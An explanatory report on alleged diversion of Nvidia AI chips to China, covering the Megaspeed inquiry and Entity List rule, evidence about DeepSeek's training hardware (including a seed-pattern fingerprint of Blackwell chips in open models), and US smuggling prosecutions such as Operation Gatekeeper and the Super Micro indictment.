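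US agencies did not answer the complaint directly. When The Straits Times asked about it, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against a Super Micro co-founder in a separate case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). The US may have held back because prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence from an active criminal inquiry, but no US official has publicly given that explanation. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. They agreed to continue discussions but released no details.

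In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences relating to the declarations. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, linked this finding to the limited information from abroad. The ministry described both in the same statement but did not say that one had led to the other. The finding does not establish that the declarations were true, and it does not cover Megaspeed itself, whose declarations the police are still investigating.

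The police assessed that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

Accounts differ on how much control she had over Megaspeed, which matters to both inquiries because it affects who can answer for the company's declarations. Koh says she was director and managing director from March to November 2023. The ministry called her chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers, and the US departments also described her as chief executive in June 2025. But Stanciuc reported that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out. Because a person can run a company without being a registered director, emails and payment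 approvals would be better evidence of her role than the company register.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that Singapore was focusing on whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law and that talks with US authorities were continuing.

### The Entity List rule of November 2026

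On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Revell (2026) wrote in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that this barred Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors. Suppliers may still apply for a licence, but BIS will presume that it should refuse. The licence requirement covers every item subject to US export regulations, not only AI chips.

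Three of the companies are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. MSFusion and Speedmatrix are in Malaysia, and the others are Megaspeed companies in Indonesia and Thailand. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes Speedmatrix as a wholly owned Megaspeed subsidiary. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as part of Alibaba, although the rule lists no parent company for Apex.

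BIS gave as its ground the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, in words quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). To see how much this claims, it helps to look at the general standard, which BIS set out in an earlier Federal Register notice. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company meets one of these descriptions:

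- it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests;
- it is involved in them now;
- it poses a significant risk of being or becoming involved in them.

BIS used only the last of these for Megaspeed. It did not find in its rule that diversion had happened, or identify a chip, a shipment or a recipient in China. Officials may still have had evidence of past diversion and disclosed as little as possible to protect a criminal case.

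A committee of officials from several departments made the decision, and the law allowed it to act without giving the companies notice or a chance to comment. No court tested the evidence. Some reports nevertheless treated the listing as an accusation of a past act. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters story, first described Megaspeed as "alleged by US authorities to have diverted" chips to China, but later said, more accurately, that US authorities were investigating whether the company had done so.

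Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. Malaysia's trade ministry said its investment agency would advise every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. If operators end their contracts, Megaspeed may have to move its servers. This could make the remaining questions harder to answer, because inspectors would later find racks that had been emptied for an innocent reason.

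### Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre

Four days after BIS filed its rule, Bloomberg reported that Blackwell chips were in the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Bloomberg's evidence came from loan documents of two Chinese companies (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered hardware at the site as collateral. A serial number in filings from November 2026 identified part of this hardware as a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent in Tokyo. In late 2025, it borrowed 90 million yuan from a finance-leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Its documents described a GB200 server at the same site.

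The companies declared in the filings that Blackwell hardware was in Shanghai. Borrowers have a motive to exaggerate what they own, and one could copy a serial number from a rack elsewhere. But a false number would be risky, because a lender can check it against the label on the machine. The description of the GB200 server is weaker evidence if no serial number came with it. The size of the larger loan suggests that the rack was not the only collateral. At around $50,000 per Blackwell chip, the chips in one rack would cost about $3.6 million, a quarter of what the bank lent.

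If the rack is in Shanghai, someone almost certainly violated the US ban on sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence. The loan filing is better evidence of a violation than any of the trade statistics because it lists a specific barred machine at a specific site in China. Customs totals show only that expensive computers entered Malaysia.

It also weakens Jensen Huang's past argument that such systems were too big to smuggle. The rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Whether whole or in parts, it must have travelled as freight, so a carrier or warehouse probably has a record of it.

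The filings do not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. The borrowers are other companies, and a person or company with ties to a data centre does not necessarily own or supply the equipment its tenants install. Megaspeed's records include the $804 million order for GB300s, so it was trying to buy the same type of system, as were many other companies.

Investigators could use the serial number to trace the rack through the manufacturer's sales records, which should show who first bought it, where it went and whom the buyer named as the end user. If the records list Megaspeed or one of its suppliers, they would document a link between the company and a barred machine in China; if they list an unrelated buyer, the filing would be evidence of smuggling by someone else. By early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor the US government had published the result of such a search.

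An earlier Bloomberg report came closer to tracing hardware from its buyer to a user in China, but the chips involved were once legal to export there. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), a person familiar with the purchase said that Aperia Cloud Services, one of the Singapore companies in the fraud prosecutions, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips. Chinese government filings later linked those servers to an AI company in Shanghai. The transfer's legality depends on whether it happened before the US restricted the H800 in October 2023. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company had acquired the servers or whether Alice Huang was involved.

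### Megaspeed's denial and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed said in mid-November 2026 that its business was legitimate and lawful and that it complied with US export controls, AsiaOne reported. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, and that no verifiable evidence supported the press claims. It made that last statement before Bloomberg reported the serial number, which outsiders with the right records could verify. Megaspeed could help its case by publishing its servers' serial numbers and locations, though its customers might object.

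Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he wrote in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He added that he had seen the recent reports of possible diversion and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them.

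These statements describe what he and his company believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed had sent thousands of chips to China. They matter mainly for Nvidia's liability, since what a seller knew is often decisive in export cases.

Answering a question from Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The remark was about smuggling in general and did not name Megaspeed. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

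Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This bears on the evidence because someone with a personal tie to a customer's chief executive is not a neutral judge of that customer. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed this during their dealings and had never given her confidential information. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and the suspicion, even if correct, would not show where any server went.

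Nvidia's files are likely to be more useful than its chief executive's memory. They should contain the records Commerce requested in May 2025, and perhaps records of the sale of the rack in Shanghai. Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the matter. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

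## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Analysts in the DeepSeek dispute mostly start with a finished AI model and try to work out which chips the company used to develop it, whereas investigators in the Singapore cases are trying to trace servers to their users. The first figures the analysts had came from DeepSeek itself, in December 2024.

### One training run and a whole fleet

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The report measures computing time in chip-hours, so 2,048 chips working for one hour count as 2,048 chip-hours.

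| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (learning from a large body of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (adjusting the model's behaviour) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price, so the figure is not an amount it actually paid. DeepSeek stated that the total left out earlier research and test runs. The total also excludes the price of the cluster. At the roughly $35,000 per chip implied by Megaspeed's purchases, 2,048 chips would cost about $72 million.

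In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the US data company Scale AI, told CNBC that his understanding was that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not discuss them because of the export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Wang did not explain the basis for his claim, and Sherwood News described most of the suspicion at the time as speculation.

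Wang's claim is compatible with DeepSeek's, though many people took it as a rebuttal. Wang was describing everything the company owned, not just the chips used in the one training run DeepSeek described. A company with 50,000 chips could have trained V3 on 4% of them. Training it on all 50,000 at the same efficiency would have taken less than two and a half days.

The semiconductor consulting firm SemiAnalysis published its own estimate on 31 January in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). According to Silicon Wire's *DeepSeek V3.2*, the firm estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types and had invested more than $500 million in Nvidia hardware. The chip total matches Wang's, but SemiAnalysis believed that only about 10,000 of the chips were H100s, so its estimate supports only part of what Wang said.

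Silicon Wire adds that DeepSeek reportedly got some H100s before the restrictions tightened. That would not make them lawful, since the H100 needed a licence from the start. Buying 50,000 chips with the $500 million would also mean paying $10,000 each, less than the price of even an H20, so either DeepSeek spent much more or it did not own all the chips it could use.

A large stock of chips at DeepSeek would not be surprising in itself. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that used AI for trading. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it had 1,000 graphics processors by 2019, and it later spent heavily on two data centres. CSIS found that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had so many chips at the time. Any A100s that High-Flyer bought before late August 2022 would have been legal.

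### The committee, the official and Nvidia

On 16 April 2025, the same House committee that had written about Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked* and demanded answers from Nvidia about DeepSeek's chips (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). According to Huot-Marchand's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (2025), the committee claimed that DeepSeek was using advanced Nvidia chips in violation of US export rules.

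The committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), then stated as fact that Nvidia chips had been "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek and that the company had acquired them through shell companies and other vendors, although the committee had only just asked Nvidia for its records. Two days after the report came out, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), by researchers at the University of Virginia, reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls. The techniques DeepSeek described did not reveal any evasion, but the committee might have had other kinds of evidence.

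Nvidia handed over documents, and the House Select Committee on China later argued in a letter to the Commerce Department that they showed Nvidia's support had allowed DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically. Technical support is not evidence of diversion, since Nvidia could lawfully have helped a customer make better use of H800s. But an engineer who helps a customer speed up its software usually has to know which chip it runs on, so support records may be among the best evidence outside China of which chips DeepSeek used.

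The most specific official claim came in June 2025, when an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to reach US chips remotely in data centres there. The official declined to say whether any evasion had succeeded. NDTV republished the Reuters story under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which stated that the evasion had happened.

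DeepSeek could also have had "access" to H100s by renting them in Malaysia, which was generally legal at the time. Three other unnamed sources made the stronger claim to Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the US banned their sale to China, though far fewer than the 50,000 that Wang had mentioned. Reuters could not verify the number.

In January, Nvidia had already described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with US export rules, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. In June, an Nvidia spokesman told Reuters, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." The spokesman did not describe the review. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or the shell companies.

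These are the main claims from this period, sorted by what they cover:

| Who | Claim | One run or the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | V3's training run |
| Wang, January 2025 | about 50,000 H100s | fleet |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | about 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types | fleet |
| House committee, April 2025 | diverted Nvidia chips | fleet |
| US official, June 2025 | "large volumes" of H100s | everything DeepSeek could use |
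| Three Reuters sources, June 2025 | H100s, but far fewer than 50,000 | fleet |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | DeepSeek "used" H800s, not H100s | unclear |

Nvidia's reply conflicts with the three sources only if it was about every chip DeepSeek had. If Nvidia meant only the chips used to train V3 and R1, DeepSeek could have trained both models on H800s and kept a smaller stock of H100s for other work.

DeepSeek's own account is not conclusive, because the company had a reason to name the H800 whether or not that was true. Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek would be confessing to a violation of US law if it admitted training on H100s in its data centre.

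### Checking the training figures

Anyone can check whether 2.664 million hours would have been enough to pretrain V3. The standard estimate of the computing needed is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the developer trains it on. For every token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

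V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts". DeepSeek divided much of the model into sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them, so about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 billion chip-seconds
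- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 343 trillion operations per second for each chip

An H800 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so DeepSeek would have used about 35% of it, which is ordinary. Developers often get about a third of the peak, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek had more unused capacity than this suggests, because it ran most of the heavy matrix calculations at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. The same speed is only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The fairest figure is somewhere between the two, since DeepSeek kept some parts of the calculation, such as the attention operations, at higher precision.

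The calculation depends on counting only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion would imply that each chip had run at about 6,200 trillion operations a second, more than six times its 16-bit peak, which would suggest that DeepSeek had lied.

The calculation is much better for detecting a figure that is too low than for confirming one that is possible. At the full 16-bit peak, DeepSeek would have needed about 920,000 chip-hours, so there would have been good reason to doubt a reported figure of 500,000. But if DeepSeek had used 5.3 million hours and reported half, the calculation would not have revealed it. Each chip would have averaged about 17% of its 16-bit peak, which is also possible for a less efficient run. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the hours and the number of tokens.

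The sum also does not confirm the number of chips. Dividing the hours among 2,048 chips gives a run of 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months, but 4,096 chips would have used the same number of chip-hours in 27 days.

The University of Virginia researchers came to a similar view. They could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware. They considered buying H800s to reproduce the speed-up with DeepSeek's low-level code, but expected this to be slow and expensive. Even a successful test would show only that the speed-up was possible on H800s.

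They suggested looking instead at secondary signs such as power consumption, which could help establish the size of the fleet. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 2,048 chips would draw at most 2.6 megawatts and 50,000 would draw at most 64, a difference that is hard to hide from a power company. But power consumption would not show whether the chips were H800s or H100s, because the two draw about the same amount.

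The two chips also have the same peak speed, so training calculations give the same result for either one. An analyst can distinguish them only by the links between chips.

### The slower links as a clue

Nvidia cut the speed at which H800s exchange data to about half that of the H100, according to a Reuters report cited by Sherwood News. DeepSeek's technical report describes many techniques meant to cope with slow communication.

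V3's chips must exchange a great deal of data because the experts for a single token may be on chips in several servers. DeepSeek found that, without optimization, the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as calculating. Nvidia's NVLink carried data between the eight chips in each server at 160 gigabytes a second, and a network called InfiniBand carried it between servers at 50 gigabytes a second.

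DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, to reduce traffic on InfiniBand, the slower network between servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside. Because NVLink was 3.2 times as fast, a token could be sent to an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding delay. The engineers also set aside 20 of each chip's processing units, about 15%, to manage this traffic, and arranged the work so that chips could exchange data for one batch while calculating another.

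DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a technique that splits individual calculations between chips. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, usually over NVLink, so the H800's slower links would make the technique much less efficient.

All this fits the H800, but the four-server limit would also have helped a cluster of H100s with the same network, because Nvidia slowed NVLink on the H800, not InfiniBand. The NVLink speed and the choice not to use tensor parallelism are stronger evidence of H800s. On H100s, NVLink would have been more than six times as fast as InfiniBand, and engineers would probably have balanced the traffic differently.

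The engineering is modest evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but little evidence of what other chips the company owned. Software written for H800s also runs on H100s, so a company that owned both might design for the slower chip in order to use either. The description of the cluster also comes from DeepSeek, which had a reason not to mention H100s.

### The Blackwell allegations

By late 2025 the dispute had shifted to Blackwell chips. This was potentially more serious for DeepSeek because these chips, unlike H800s, had never been legal to sell in China without a licence.

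In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. By this account, smugglers had installed servers in data centres outside China, waited for the suppliers to inspect them, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China in pieces. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and that the scheme seemed far-fetched, but that it would pursue any tip.

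In February 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not explain how the US government had got this information. Nvidia declined to comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, citing US intelligence sources.

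None of these accusers published evidence that outsiders could examine. There was also a possible explanation other than smuggling. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Such purchases could explain how a Chinese developer used Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but not how any reached Inner Mongolia.

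### How a model file can reveal a chip

The first public technical evidence appeared on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit, examined models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download and reported that six of them contained numerical patterns matching Blackwell chips.

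The method depends on how developers set a model's random-looking starting values, which training then adjusts. A program generates these values from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values on the same setup. To save time, the chip divides the work among many threads, each of which produces its own fixed sequence of numbers. The threads take turns filling in positions, so the arrangement of the values depends on the number of threads.

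For example, suppose that thread A produces 7, 2, 9, thread B produces 4, 8, 1, thread C produces 5, 3, 6 and thread D produces 0, 6, 2. The first eight positions then look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads (A–C) | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Four threads (A–D) | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

An investigator who knew the sequences could tell from the finished row how many threads had filled it.

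Nvidia chips use many more threads. For a large enough job, each of a chip's processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, runs 2,048 of them. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the totals:

| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 (SXM version), H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
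| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values, so nobody can read the number of threads directly from the file. But some values barely change, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data, and many others keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue's team tried different seeds and thread counts until it found the combination that best reproduced these traces. It then tested that combination on parts of the model it had not used in the search.

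This second test matters because the search covered about six trillion combinations, and some would seem to fit by luck. The team expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. One of Nvidia's own models, partly trained on GB200s, showed the expected 152 processing units.

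The team also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The only other chip it identified that could explain the match was AMD's MI300X, which US rules also restrict. The team confirmed that the MI300X produces the same arrangement when configured to use 148 or 152 processing units. It ruled out the AMD chip for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining 377 values that the two companies' chips calculate slightly differently. The model matched Nvidia in 363 and AMD in none. The team could not settle the question this way for the other five models, but considered AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in this unusual way.

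The change from Hopper to Blackwell came at different times for the four companies. Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwell chips each training run would have needed:

| Developer | Last Hopper match before the change | First Blackwell match | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
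| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a later version of it, so it adds little independent evidence. For several other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, the newest models the team could read still matched Hopper.

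The estimates of chip numbers are rough. The team used the same formula as in the V3 calculation and assumed 35% of peak speed, a run of two to three months in most cases, and the same type of chip throughout. Its wider range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips. For V3, the formula gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2,048. But the calculation relies on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens, so the match shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

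The traces do little to settle the older dispute. Those in V3 match Nvidia's Hopper chips, but the H800 and H100 are both Hopper chips with the same number of processing units, and they leave the same pattern. DePue's table lists the H800 for V3 only because DeepSeek had named that chip.

The method makes public information much less dependent on what developers disclose. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded ones in 2026 and found that developers seldom disclosed their training hardware. But now that DePue has published the method, developers can probably avoid leaving a trace by generating the starting values in another way. The absence of a Blackwell pattern in a future model will therefore be weaker evidence that its developer had no Blackwell chips.

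### Why the trace does not show where the chip was

A Blackwell chip in Inner Mongolia and one in Malaysia produce the same starting values if they use the same software and seed. The pattern also does not depend on who bought the chip or who owns the data centre, and the developer can copy the finished model anywhere. DePue therefore did not claim to have established where the chips were, how the companies had got access to them or whether anyone had broken export law.

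The trace also shows only which kind of chip created the model's starting values. Creating them takes very little computing, so a developer could do it on a few Blackwell chips and then train the model on something else. There is usually no reason to do this, and DePue thought the companies had probably trained on Blackwell too. Companies do sometimes mix hardware, though. Moonshot built its Kimi K2.7-Code model on older weights that match Hopper, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300.

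The press was often less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* attributed the claim that the developers had trained the models on "banned" chips to the researchers, although the article itself allowed that Blackwell hardware might reach China "physically or virtually". The headline of Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) includes a question about how the chips got "there", which readers could easily take to mean China.

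Whether DeepSeek's use of the chips was legal depends on where they were and who owned them, which can't be determined from the model itself. If the chips were in China, someone almost certainly violated US law, since Unemployment Labs knew of no reported licence for such exports. If a Malaysian cloud company owned them and rented them to DeepSeek, this was generally lawful when DeepSeek trained V4. If they were in a Malaysian server owned by a Chinese company's subsidiary, they would fall under the licence rule whose reach BIS and its critics dispute.

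There was enough hardware outside China for the second or third explanation. Owen cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Running all five training runs at once would have taken about 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or around 3% of that number, though many of the imported chips were probably Hoppers. Unemployment Labs also cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into Malaysian data centres for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. These figures make remote access a realistic explanation, though they don't show that DeepSeek rented chips in Malaysia.

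The traces therefore support only part of what the US official told Reuters in February 2026. If the forthcoming model was V4, as seems likely, the official was probably right that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips. The official's statement is still the only evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia.

The Shanghai loan filing, by contrast, places a GB300 rack at an address in China but does not identify the AI developer, if any, that used it. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro would have needed around 30 such racks. To connect a Blackwell trace with smuggling, investigators would need a record tying a training run to particular machines, such as a cluster log listing the chips' serial numbers, and proof of where those machines were at the time.

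## US criminal cases against suppliers and brokers

US federal agents can search offices, seize phones and obtain bank records, whereas the analysts studying DeepSeek's chips had only published files and unnamed sources. Since August 2025 prosecutors have used such evidence to charge people with sending barred Nvidia chips to China. These are the main cases in which they allege completed shipments:

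| Case | Hardware | Route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | charges against two people |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s, plus H100s and H200s that agents stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | charges against four people |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | to China, Hong Kong and other places | guilty pleas by one man and his company; charges against two more people |
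| Super Micro, March 2026 | at least $510 million of servers | Taiwan, then an unnamed Southeast Asian country | one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large when charged |
| EarthMade, October 2026 | more than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | charges against one person |

No other pleas, and no verdicts or sentences, appear to have been reported by then.

A US criminal case usually starts with either a complaint, which is an agent's sworn statement, or a grand jury indictment. Both require only probable cause, a much lower standard than the one for conviction, and the defence has no chance to challenge the evidence beforehand. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than a charge because the defendant admits the crime before a judge, although some defendants plead guilty mainly to avoid a longer sentence.

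### The guilty pleas in Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

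It is unclear how much of the $160 million worth of chips reached China. The department's figure includes attempted exports, but CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reported that Hao Global had sold chips worth that amount to Chinese businesses. Some of those chips may not have been delivered, and agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the operation. The department did not say how many chips were involved. At the roughly $35,000 per chip implied by Megaspeed's purchases, $160 million would buy about 4,600. The true number could be higher, because that price includes a share of the server.

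Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Hsu's plea does not prove their guilt. Gong, who owns a New York technology company, is accused of conspiring to smuggle goods. According to the complaint, his co-conspirators bought chips through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence. Prosecutors allege that workers then relabelled the chips in US warehouses and that the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

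Yuan heads the US subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. Prosecutors accuse him of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control law. They allege that he helped organise inspections of the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and discussed a false story for getting detained goods released.

The announcement lists China, Hong Kong and "other destinations" but does not mention Singapore, Malaysia or any other Southeast Asian country. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) nevertheless lists Gatekeeper among four cases in which the shipments supposedly passed through a Southeast Asian port. Hsu's plea is good evidence that people smuggled H100s and H200s on a large scale, but it is little evidence that the chips went through Southeast Asia.

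### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 a court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate the export control act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

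The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the servers' alleged route to China. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if the company would use them itself. The servers often went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The indictment covers servers with H100, H200 and Blackwell B200 chips.

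According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the three were accused of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. Much of the remaining $2 billion worth may also have gone to China, since the announcement describes a scheme that lasted longer than those few weeks, but prosecutors have not published a total for the servers that reached China.

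The number of servers is also uncertain. An FBI official said "hundreds", but prosecutors allege that the defendants set up "thousands" of dummy servers to stand in for machines already in China. If the official meant only the $510 million worth of servers, each would have cost more than $500,000, which is high but possible for Blackwell hardware.

The dummies are relevant to the charge of defrauding the United States. The defendants allegedly used them to pass a Super Micro audit in August 2025, then reused some for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification that December. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that Chang helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Comparing a company's imports with its data-centre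 capacity will not reveal diversion if the capacity figures come from such leases.

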